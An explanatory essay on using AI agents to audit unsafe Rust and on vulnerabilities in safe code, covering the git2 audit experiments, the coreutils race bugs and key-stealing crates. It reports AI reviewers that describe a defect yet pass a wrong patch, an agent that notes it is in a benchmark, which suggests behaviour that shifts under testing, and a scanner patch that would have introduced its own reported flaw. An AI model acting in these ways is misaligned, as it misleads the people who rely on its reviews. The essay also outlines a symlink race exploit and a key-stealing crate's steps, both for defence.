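However well a team guards its core, somebody has to audit the unsafe code inside it. AI agents could do much of this work, because a machine can check a good report of a soundness bug. Suppose an agent audits the `bytes` crate, in the version with `make_room`, and submits this program:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
use bytes::Bytes;

fn main() {
    let mut list = Bytes::new(4);
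    for b in 0..4 {
        list.push(b);
    }
    list.make_room();
    list.push(9); // Miri reports a write outside the storage
}
```

The compiler confirms that the program contains no unsafe code, and Miri confirms that it has undefined behaviour, so the crate is unsound no matter who wrote the program. If the agent reports nothing, the owners have no comparable proof that the crate is sound. They know only that one search found no flaw, as with Anderson's tiger teams.

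### A controlled test on git2

Momeu and Sen, who also demonstrated the ssh2 bug, had agents audit git2-rs, the human-written binding to libgit2. Each agent could read the Rust and C code, write programs, and run them under Miri or a sanitizer. It could read the internet but not post there, and it had no fuzzer.

They ran 24 audits with two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some agents received only a request to audit the crate. Others also received one or more kinds of guidance:

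- objectives, which told the agent to look for undefined behaviour, inadequate safety contracts, and differences from the C library's behaviour
- a list of nine common causes of undefined behaviour
- evidence rules, under which each report must cover one underlying cause, include output from an actual run, and claim no more than that output shows
- a target of 25 findings that meet those rules

Nobody knows how many defects git2 contains, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share the agents found. Instead, they counted the distinct defects the agents found, leaving out any already described in the project's public issue tracker because an agent could have copied those. A third model, Claude Fable 5.2, graded every finding without being told which model or guidance had produced it.

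The audits cost $87 in total and produced 838 findings. The grader marked one as false, nine as undecided and 46 as real but trivial. The false one reported a panic that the function's documentation mentions. Many findings were duplicates, and together they covered 86 distinct defects. Of these, 36 were undefined behaviour, and 51 of the 86 were not public.

| Model and guidance | Non-public defects found in each of three audits | Findings that met the evidence rules |
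|---|---|---|
| Claude, request only | 15, 19, 28 | 51% |
| Claude, all guidance | 12, 18, 16 | 81% |
| DeepSeek, request only | 18, 0, 14 | 31% |
| DeepSeek, objectives | 7, 1, 5 | 40% |
| DeepSeek, list of causes | 17, 17, 15 | 17% |
| DeepSeek, evidence rules | 2, 7, 9 | 78% |
| DeepSeek, target | 30, 30, 22 | 35% |
| DeepSeek, all guidance | 14, 20, 18 | 74% |

One false finding in 838 is remarkably low, but that figure rests mostly on the opinion of a model from the same company as one of the auditors. No person graded the findings. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded a random sample of 50, including 15 it had written itself, and found none false. Agents also reran the 33 programs stored with that sample, and 31 gave the recorded result. A sample of this size shows only that the true share of false findings is probably below 6%, according to Momeu and Sen, though even 6% would be low.

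### What the agents did with and without guidance

One of git2's bugs shows how the agents worked. A `Diff` lists the changes between two versions of a project, and the C object behind it keeps a pointer to the repository. libgit2 doesn't allow two threads to use the same object at once, but git2 contained a one-line `unsafe impl` declaring that a `Diff` may move to another thread. A safe program could therefore do the following:

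1. It opens a repository, creates a `Diff` from it, and moves the `Diff` to a second thread.
2. The second thread asks the `Diff` for statistics, which makes libgit2 load data into the repository object.
3. The first thread, which still has the repository, does something that reads the same data.

This is a data race. The test program appeared to run normally, but ThreadSanitizer, a tool that detects data races, reported the race in all ten runs. Of the 24 audits, 21 reported the bug. Five of those stored a ThreadSanitizer report, five argued from the code alone, and 11 pointed to a report already in the tracker.

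The agents could often recognise a defect just by reading. There were 505 findings about defects that Miri or a sanitizer had confirmed in at least one audit. The agent had run nothing in 231 of these, and the grader accepted all 231, though some only cited the public report.

The agents mostly looked for what they were asked to find. When given no objectives, they reported memory errors and wrong behaviour, but no non-public defect in a safety contract and no unnecessary unsafe code. When the researchers asked Claude specifically for unnecessary unsafe code, it filed 28 findings in 56 minutes for $13.48. Its patches removed 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, and the crate's tests still passed. A project like Bun, with thousands of unsafe blocks, could benefit from this kind of audit. Listing objectives can also narrow the search too much, as DeepSeek's low counts in the table suggest, so a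 team may get better results by running a separate audit for each objective.

Agents seldom supplied good evidence unless told to. Claude stored a report from Miri or a sanitizer with only three of its 99 unguided findings. With all the guidance, all its findings included output from a run. But agents held to this stricter standard also dropped real defects that they couldn't reproduce. Across all the audits, the graders disagreed with 104 of 716 decisions not to report a suspicion. An owner should therefore ask for the list of abandoned suspicions and read it.

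Agents also stopped early. Three DeepSeek audits mostly repeated entries from the tracker and finished within 19 minutes, having spent at most $0.40 of a $10 budget. Setting a target number of findings made DeepSeek search longer but had no clear effect on Claude, which filed 26 when asked for at least 60.

### Do agents invent bugs to meet a target?

An agent given a target might invent defects to meet it, so Momeu and Sen also set a target that the agents couldn't meet. They asked for 25 new defects in aws-lc-rs, a binding to Amazon's cryptographic library in which they had previously found few.

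The six audits, three by each model, produced nine findings. All six found the same real bug, in which the crate treats part of an encryption key's data as initialised although the C library never wrote it. The other three findings were trivial. The grader judged none of the nine false but five slightly overstated. Each agent reported that it had missed the target and explained why it had stopped.

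This is encouraging, though agents may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 15 of its 18 audits of git2, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark. The researchers couldn't check Claude's reasoning for this because it was hidden.

### Audits of 19 crates

Momeu and Sen then used what they had learned to audit 19 widely used crates, including bindings to OpenSSL, SQLite and Chrome's JavaScript engine. They confirmed 269 distinct findings, 213 of them undefined behaviour. A program with no unsafe code of its own could trigger 191 of those. The median audit cost $42. An audit of the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces took under two hours and found 11 more cases.

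Independent agents reran the programs, and the researchers also reran the ones behind each of the 78 findings they reported. By 25 November 2026, the maintainers had fixed 24 of these findings and rejected none. The other 54, including the ssh2 bug, were still open, and the researchers had yet to report another 118 confirmed findings. Maintainers can therefore become the new bottleneck even if nearly every report is correct.

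An attacker can't exploit most of these bugs unless a program misuses the crate in a particular way. There are exceptions, such as a bug that lets a crafted file in a Git repository make gitui, a program for working with Git, read outside a buffer.

### Why did earlier auditors see so many false alarms?

The security firm SRLabs reported in *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) that about 80% of its AI tools' findings were false. The tools also missed most of the critical vulnerabilities that the firm's human auditors found. They were especially bad at noticing when one part of the code broke an assumption made in another, which is the mistake in `make_room`.

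Better models explain part of the difference. SRLabs was writing in June 2025, when Claude 4.0 Sonnet was a leading model. Its auditors also had to check each finding by hand, whereas later users made the agent prove its claims first. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, Davidoff (2026) describes asking GPT-5.5 for tests that fail under Miri and discarding any finding that Miri didn't confirm. This produced dozens of reports, including an out-of-bounds write in an image decoder. Davidoff's earlier fuzzing had missed that bug because it occurs only on 32-bit computers with very large images. In *rust-in-peace*, Sergei G (2026) reports 63 findings confirmed by a working demonstration and 33 resolved by maintainers, and warns that AI findings based on reading alone are mostly noise.

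The property being checked also matters. Miri and the sanitizers can confirm a memory error in any program, but much of SRLabs' work is on blockchain software, where a flaw may be a broken rule that no general tool checks for.

The rate also depends on what counts as a true finding. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 41 were real problems, but the maintainers considered only five of them vulnerabilities. The service was therefore right 91% of the time if any real problem counts, but 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count. One of the four false reports included a patch that would have introduced the flaw described in the report.

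Anthropic reported in May 2026 that 1,752 findings its Mythos model had rated high or critical had been checked, mostly by outside security firms, and that 90.6% were valid. VulnCheck questions the company's figures, partly because five earlier Mythos findings in curl turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

### How much do the audits miss?

The owners of a core cannot infer what an agent missed from a high rate of true findings. The best single audit of git2 found 30 of the 51 non-public defects, so it missed at least 21, and the worst found none. A team that had run only the worst audit might have concluded that the tracker already listed every defect.

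Repeating an audit helps because results vary so much. Of the 51 defects, 15 each appeared in only one of the 24 audits. Three DeepSeek audits given all the guidance found 25 non-public defects between them, but only ten appeared in all three.

Comparing two auditors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects remain undiscovered. Claude's three fully guided audits found 26 non-public defects, including 18 of DeepSeek's 25, or 72%. If Claude had also found 72% of the defects that DeepSeek missed, git2 would contain about 36 in total. But the 24 audits together found 51. Some of the extra defects were of kinds, such as memory leaks, that the fully guided audits weren't asked to look for. The estimate also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. If some are hard for every model to find, two auditors can report mostly the same defects and still miss many others.

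curl's history points the same way. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) mentions that Mythos found only one low-severity problem in its first scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* then reported 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found after that scan, including one from 25 years earlier.

Agents do worse when they have to approve code instead of looking for bugs in it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models whether finished pieces of Python code were correct. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected about half of the correct code.

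Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let three Claude models run tests while reviewing 90 patches. Even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches, though it rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. These figures may overstate the reviewers' errors, because 32 of the "wrong" patches failed tests of behaviour that the original request may not have required. Both studies also concern ordinary correctness, which is harder to define than memory safety. Owners still have good reason not to treat an agent's approval of unsafe code as an audit.

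### Do the author and the auditor share blind spots?

Suppose an auditor misses 30% of errors. Adding a second auditor whose mistakes are unrelated would reduce that to 9%, but adding one with exactly the same weaknesses would leave it at 30%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI author and an AI reviewer from the same model family are close to the second case, because they share training data and design. A model that doesn't account for libssh2 freeing a buffer on the next call may write the ssh2 bug and then approve it.

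The measurements so far only partly support this. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude caught 43% of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 57%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the programs alone, Claude scored higher than the outside models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also doesn't show whether a model can recognise its own mistakes.

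*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) does use natural mistakes. It compares how often a review repaired a failing draft or broke a working one:

| Author | Reviewer | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

Changing the reviewer improved Codex's work a little and made Claude's worse, so a reviewer's skill seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

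Models from one family tend to catch the same errors. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus in one setting rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Claude Haiku in one setting rejected 27. They both rejected 22 of these patches, compared with about 14 expected if their choices were independent. The models may reason similarly, or some errors may be easier for any reviewer to see.

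*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) calls for a controlled test that plants known errors and compares reviewers from the same and different model families. No one appears to have run such a test on unsafe Rust. Momeu and Sen had agents audit code that people wrote, so they didn't test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Their results do suggest that a second model is worth paying for, since Claude and DeepSeek, when given all the guidance, each found seven or eight non-public defects that the other missed, and a DeepSeek audit cost about $3.

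### What do people still have to decide?

Agents mainly check what someone tells them to check, so the owners of a core have to decide which properties matter. Shen and colleagues found that in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model had described the defect but passed the patch anyway, on the grounds that the defect didn't matter or that nobody had asked for the behaviour in question. Only the people responsible for the code can settle whether a defect matters or a behaviour is required.

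**What a contract should say.** git2 has an unsafe function, `from_raw`, that builds a Rust object from a C pointer. Its documentation didn't mention that the new object takes ownership of the memory, so a caller could free it as well. The two grading models disagreed about whether omissions like this are serious or are things any caller should know. One rated 14 of the 17 contract findings trivial, and the other rated 14 of them real defects. A maintainer has to decide what callers can be expected to know, because changing a public contract affects code that the agent never saw.

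**Which fixes to accept.** The fix for git2's `Diff` bug removed the guarantee that a `Diff` can move between threads. This was correct, but it could stop existing programs from compiling, including some that never triggered the race. The maintainers accepted it and labelled it a breaking change. curl's maintainers found that the scanner's patches were sometimes almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

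**Which reports deserve attention.** Momeu and Sen chose not to send 48 confirmed findings because half were trivial and the projects already knew about the other half. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes a full-time engineer who will use AI to review important crates, filter out false alarms before they reach maintainers, and judge how serious the remaining bugs are.

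## Which dangerous code carries no mark?

An audit of unsafe code looks for undefined behaviour. This function has none:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
use std::path::Path;

pub fn tidy(folder: &Path) -> std::io::Result<()> {
    std::fs::remove_dir_all(folder)
}
```

Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks only risks to memory safety, so code without it can still do serious harm. For example, the standard library function `std::fs::remove_dir_all` deletes a directory and everything inside it, and calling it doesn't require `unsafe`. If a caller passes the wrong directory, a company could lose its customer records. Safe code can also send a password to a stranger, skip a permission check or charge the wrong price.

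### The audit of Ubuntu's core utilities

The core utilities are small commands such as `cp` and `rm`, which copy and delete files. Most Linux systems use the GNU project's version, written in C. The uutils project rewrote them in Rust. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, made the Rust version the default in release 25.10.

Canonical then paid the security firm Zellic to examine the code. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. According to the audit summary quoted in Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026), seven of the 73 issues from the first round were critical. Canonical published 44 of the issues as CVEs, the standard public records of vulnerabilities. Funk's *uutils coreutils CVEs* (2026) reproduces all 44 descriptions, none of which mentions a memory error.

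Ten of the 44 explicitly describe the same kind of mistake. The program checks or prepares a file path in one system call, which is a request to the operating system, and then uses the path in another. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an article by a Rust consultancy, calls this the largest cluster in the audit. One case was in `install`, a command that copies a file into place. Simplified, it did this:

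```rust
fn install(from: &Path, to: &Path) -> io::Result<()> {
    fs::remove_file(to)?;
    let mut new = File::create(to)?;
    io::copy(&mut File::open(from)?, &mut new)?;
    Ok(())
}
```

Suppose an administrator uses it to replace `/srv/tools/report`, in a directory where another user may also create files:

1. `remove_file` deletes the old `report`.
2. Before the next line runs, the other user creates a symbolic link with the same name. A symbolic link redirects to another file, and this one points to `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its users' encrypted passwords.
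3. `File::create` receives the same path as before. The operating system looks it up again, follows the link, and opens and empties `/etc/shadow`.
4. `copy` writes the new program over the passwords.

The other user didn't have permission to access that file, but the administrator's command did. Rust's ownership rules protect the variable `to`, which never changes, but the compiler can't detect that the path now leads to a different file.

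The fix replaces `File::create` with a call that sets `create_new(true)`. The operating system then refuses to open the path if anything already exists there, even a link. It checks the path and creates the file in one step, so an attacker can't place a link there in between.

corrode notes that C programmers may avoid this mistake more easily. They often work with a file descriptor, a number that stays attached to an open file whatever happens to its name. Rust's most convenient file functions take a path and look it up every time. The standard library's own developers made a similar mistake in `remove_dir_all`, the function in the first example. corrode's *Pitfalls of Safe Rust* explains that an attacker could swap the directory for a link between the check and the deletion.

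The audit's worst bug, in corrode's view, came from doing two steps in the wrong order. The `chroot` command runs a program that sees one chosen directory as the whole file system. The Rust version entered the directory first, then looked up a user's name, which can load code libraries from inside that directory. It still had administrator rights during the lookup, so anyone who could put a file in that directory could take over the machine. GNU's version looks up the name first. Another bug made `rm -rf ./` delete the current directory while printing "Invalid input".

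### What the audit says about Rust

These results don't count against Rust's guarantee. corrode lists nine bugs in GNU's C version between 2021 and 2026, nearly all clearly memory errors, such as a buffer overflow in `pwd`. It found no equivalent in the rewrite, but concedes that such bugs have had 40 years to surface in GNU's code and that an audit can miss some.

The results are evidence against treating unmarked code as harmless. According to uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 Release*, the project fixed many of the races in response to the audit and removed dozens of uses of unsafe code in the same release. Removing unsafe code gives reviewers less to read, but judging by the 44 descriptions, it would not have prevented any of the published vulnerabilities.

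Canonical kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04 because of the races. OMG! Ubuntu's *Topic* page reports that release 26.10 moved all three to Rust. The repairs took a long time to reach some users. In May, Funk, who contributes to the rival GNU version, found three of the bugs still present in a fully updated 26.04. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) dates the security notice for one of the `mv` races to 11 November.

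### Reading files outside the permitted directory

The rust-embed flaw, a missing check on file paths, was also in safe code. RustSec (2021) reports that the `get` function generated by the crate lacked the check in development builds with the default settings. If a website passed the file name in a visitor's request straight to `get`, the visitor could ask for `../../../../etc/passwd`, in which each `..` means "go up one directory", and receive a list of the computer's user accounts. Version 6.3.0 fixed this.

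Zoghbi and colleagues point out that a text search would not have helped, because the faulty code contains neither an unsafe block nor a call to a risky standard library function. The error was a missing line, so there was no text to mark.

### Two loggers that stole keys

A hostile author can deliberately leave out the mark. On 24 September 2025 the Rust registry's team removed two crates, faster_log and async_println, that stole private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*, reports that both copied a legitimate logging crate and that people had downloaded them 7,181 and 1,243 times since May. The logging worked, so a developer who confused faster_log with the real fast_log would have noticed nothing wrong.

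Boychenko (2025), in *Two Malicious Rust Crates Impersonate Popular Logger to Steal Wallet Keys*, prints the hostile code. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the project's Rust source files with `fs::read_to_string`.
2. It searches each line for text that looks like a key.
3. It sends every match, with the file name and line number, to the thief's server through reqwest, a popular crate for web requests.

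The listing contains no unsafe block. A scanner that counts unsafe code would have given it a perfect score.

The registry has removed more such crates since then. Harvey (2026), in *crates.io*, lists five that imitated other crates in an attempt to steal login details. He also announces that the team will stop writing a blog post about each malicious crate because most show no sign of real use. Download counts therefore probably exaggerate the harm, since they include downloads by automated systems.

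A single program can still have many dependencies in which malicious code could hide. One reader of Canonical's announcement counted 523 packages in the dependency list of the Rust core utilities and asked whether anyone had audited them. People who replied explained how Ubuntu could record a program's dependencies, but none said that anyone had checked these packages for malicious code.

### What kinds of vulnerability does AI write?

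People wrote most of the code in these cases. Data on AI-written code points the same way, although most of it concerns other languages.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) ranks types of weakness by the share of cases found in AI-written files. About 62.7% of the top-ranked types concern input validation and encoding, as in the rust-embed flaw, and 20.6% concern code quality and risky library functions. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found 13,419 cases in ChatGPT's Python code where an attacker might be able to insert an operating system command, compared with 2,243 in human-written code. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found 77 types of weakness in 861 vulnerable files on GitHub, so no single mark would cover them all.

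Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published vulnerabilities back to AI-written code. By 24 March 2026 it had found 78, of which 43 were rated critical or high. One allowed a person who had never logged in to an application called MyTube to become its administrator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January to 35 in March.

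The best evidence on the other side comes from *Broken by Default* (2026), which had seven models write code in several risky areas. On average, 67% of the memory-allocation answers and 87% of the integer-arithmetic answers were vulnerable. A typical answer in C reserved `n * sizeof(int)` bytes without checking whether the multiplication overflowed, which can cause the same kind of buffer overflow as the one in Lean's runtime. In safe Rust, a request for an impossibly large list stops the program instead. But the models also failed on 56% of the input-handling tasks and 44% of the authentication tasks, and those mistakes are possible in any language.

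*AI Code in the Wild* suggests that, across a mixture of languages, most vulnerabilities in AI-written code would lie outside the code that a memory-safety mark flags for review. The share inside the marked code would be close to zero in Python or TypeScript, where ordinary code can't corrupt memory, but it could be large in C. For a mixture, the paper's figures give a rough ceiling of 37%, which assumes that every top-ranked weakness type outside input validation is a memory error. The true share must be lower, since one of the two highest-ranked types is weak cryptography. The ceiling is only a guide, because the figures are shares of weakness types rather than of individual flaws.

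### Permission as a type

Because most dangerous code is unmarked, some projects have tried to mark more of it. Tock, an operating system for small devices such as security chips, uses the compiler to control which code may call a sensitive function. Its drivers are crates that forbid unsafe code. Most of them should never be able to stop a running program, but a few need that ability.

Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Tock*, describe the solution, which looks roughly like this:

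```rust
// In the kernel
pub unsafe trait MayStop {}
pub fn stop_program(id: u32, _permit: &impl MayStop) { /* ... */ }

// In the trusted start-up code
struct Permit;
unsafe impl MayStop for Permit {}
```

1. Anyone who calls `stop_program` has to supply a value whose type implements `MayStop`.
2. Implementing that trait requires the `unsafe` keyword, so a driver that forbids unsafe code can't do it.
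3. The start-up code creates a `Permit` and hands it only to the drivers that need one.
4. Any other driver that calls `stop_program` fails to compile.

Tock's permit holds no data and is absent from the compiled program, so the check adds no run-time overhead. In safeL4, by contrast, the microkernel checks each token at run time. Tock in effect uses the `unsafe` keyword to protect something other than memory.

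An ordinary program can do this without the keyword. The shop from the earlier example could require a permit for refunds:

```rust
pub struct RefundPermit { _private: () }

pub fn refund(order: u64, cents: u64, _permit: &RefundPermit) { /* ... */ }
```

Because the field is private, only the module that defines `RefundPermit` can create one, and it does so after checking the employee's role. If an agent working in `orders` forgets the check, its code doesn't compile. Reviewers can then read one short module instead of every call to `refund`.

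The permit shows only that somebody passed the check. The agent can still refund the wrong order or keep an old permit and use it for another employee's request. The designers must also decide in advance which functions need permits, and the compiler won't flag a function they forgot.

The method is also hard to apply to files and networks, because Rust's standard library lets any crate open a file without a permit. Tock avoids this problem by using only the part of the standard library that works without an operating system. At first it allowed no other outside code, but it has since made an exception for certain cryptographic libraries. Schuermann and colleagues say that other third-party code, such as network protocols, would also be useful, but that how to trust it remains an open research question. Few commercial teams would accept such a strict limit on outside code.

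### Reports of what a package can do

Google's Capslock, for the Go language, requires less work from programmers. It finds which packages can reach the standard library functions that open files, use the network or start other programs. With Cackle, for Rust, a project's owners list what each crate may do. The build fails if a crate does anything else, and Cackle can run build scripts in a sandbox. Cargo Scan's effects cover similar operations, but a person judges each one.

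Here is how such tools should handle the cases above:

| Case | What a report would show | Would that expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| faster_log | A logger that makes web requests | Probably |
| rust-embed | A crate that reads files, as intended | No |
| `install` | A command that deletes and creates files, as intended | No |
| A wrong price | Nothing | No |

These tools are good at detecting behavior that is unusual for a package, particularly after an update. They can't detect when a package misuses an ability it needs. For example, they can't distinguish the faulty `install` from the repaired one, because both use the same abilities.

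Even faster_log isn't a simple case, because it calls reqwest rather than opening a network connection itself. The tool has to follow that call or know that reqwest counts as network access. If it follows every call, large packages will appear able to do almost anything, including things the program using them never asks for. If it skips some, it can miss malicious code that works through a reputable dependency. The owners also have to keep the list of permissions up to date, and the list gives little protection if they approve every new request just to get the build working.

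Hassnain and colleagues look for warning signs outside the code. Their tool, Cargo Sherlock, assigns a penalty to each assumption that might justify trusting a crate, such as "this author is trustworthy" or "a crate with many downloads is safe". It then finds the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty that would imply the crate is safe. The researchers generated imitation crates, which usually had much higher totals than the crates they copied. This helps against impostors like faster_log, but rust-embed's mistake came from honest developers, who would rightly be rated as trustworthy.

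### Why a wrong price has no boundary

An automatic check can catch some errors in safe code, even though the code carries no mark. One example from corrode is multiplying a price by a quantity, both stored as 32-bit numbers. An order for 100,000 items at $500 each should cost $50 million. That total in cents doesn't fit in 32 bits, so a normal release build would charge $7,050,327.04. One line in the project's settings makes the program stop instead.

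No setting catches a wrong rule. Suppose orders of $50 or more ship free:

```rust
let free_shipping = total_cents > 5000;
```

This line charges for shipping when an order costs exactly $50. It should use `>=`, but only someone who knows the shop's rule can tell.

Marking works for memory safety because Rust's designers could list the few operations that can break it. No such list exists for pricing errors, which could come from this comparison, a tax table, a database query that returns last year's prices, or a line that passes along the wrong customer. A `Price` type with a private field would keep the rounding rules in one module, but other code could still give that module the wrong quantity. If the shop marked every line that can affect a price, reviewers would still have to read most of the program. A specification that stated the shipping rule correctly would at least give them something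 to check the code against.

A team can still mark code by subject. SRLabs argues that security problems concentrate where a program enforces a policy, such as when it logs people in, grants permissions or moves money. For changes to such code, it recommends writing down the intended rules, adding at least one test of something that must not happen, and having a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. A `CODEOWNERS` file could send these changes to the right people. But unlike the `unsafe` boundary, this one is only a convention, so the compiler won't report an error if an agent puts a payment rule in `reports`.

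### Does the mark free attention or misdirect it?

Supporters of marking argue that it leaves reviewers more time for logic. Someone reading `install` in C has to consider buffer sizes and freed memory as well as symbolic links, whereas in safe Rust they can concentrate on the links. The core utilities audit is consistent with this, since Zellic found many logic errors and published no memory errors. But the same auditors weren't given the C version, so the audit doesn't show that Rust made them better at finding logic errors. Cargo Scan's figures measure how much code an auditor can set aside, but they don't measure how the auditor uses the time saved.

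The opposite worry is that reviewers relax when they see no unsafe code. Most of the developers Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed did review safe code less thoroughly. That could be a sensible use of limited time or the start of neglect, and the interviews don't show which. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises earlier research in which developers trusted AI's output too much, skipped careful review, and rated AI-written code as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. That research didn't study marks, but it suggests that people already inclined to trust an agent's work may treat "no unsafe code" as one more reason not to read it.

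None of these studies compares reviewers who see a mark with reviewers who don't. A simple trial would give two groups the same safe Rust code with a missing permission check, tell only one group that the compiler had found no unsafe code, and count how many people in each group noticed the error.

Under the strictest form of partial review, reviewers never open unmarked files, so nobody would have read the faulty lines of `install`, however alert the reviewers were. Marking can free time to check logic only if the team assigns someone to spend that time on the code that handles paths, permissions and money.
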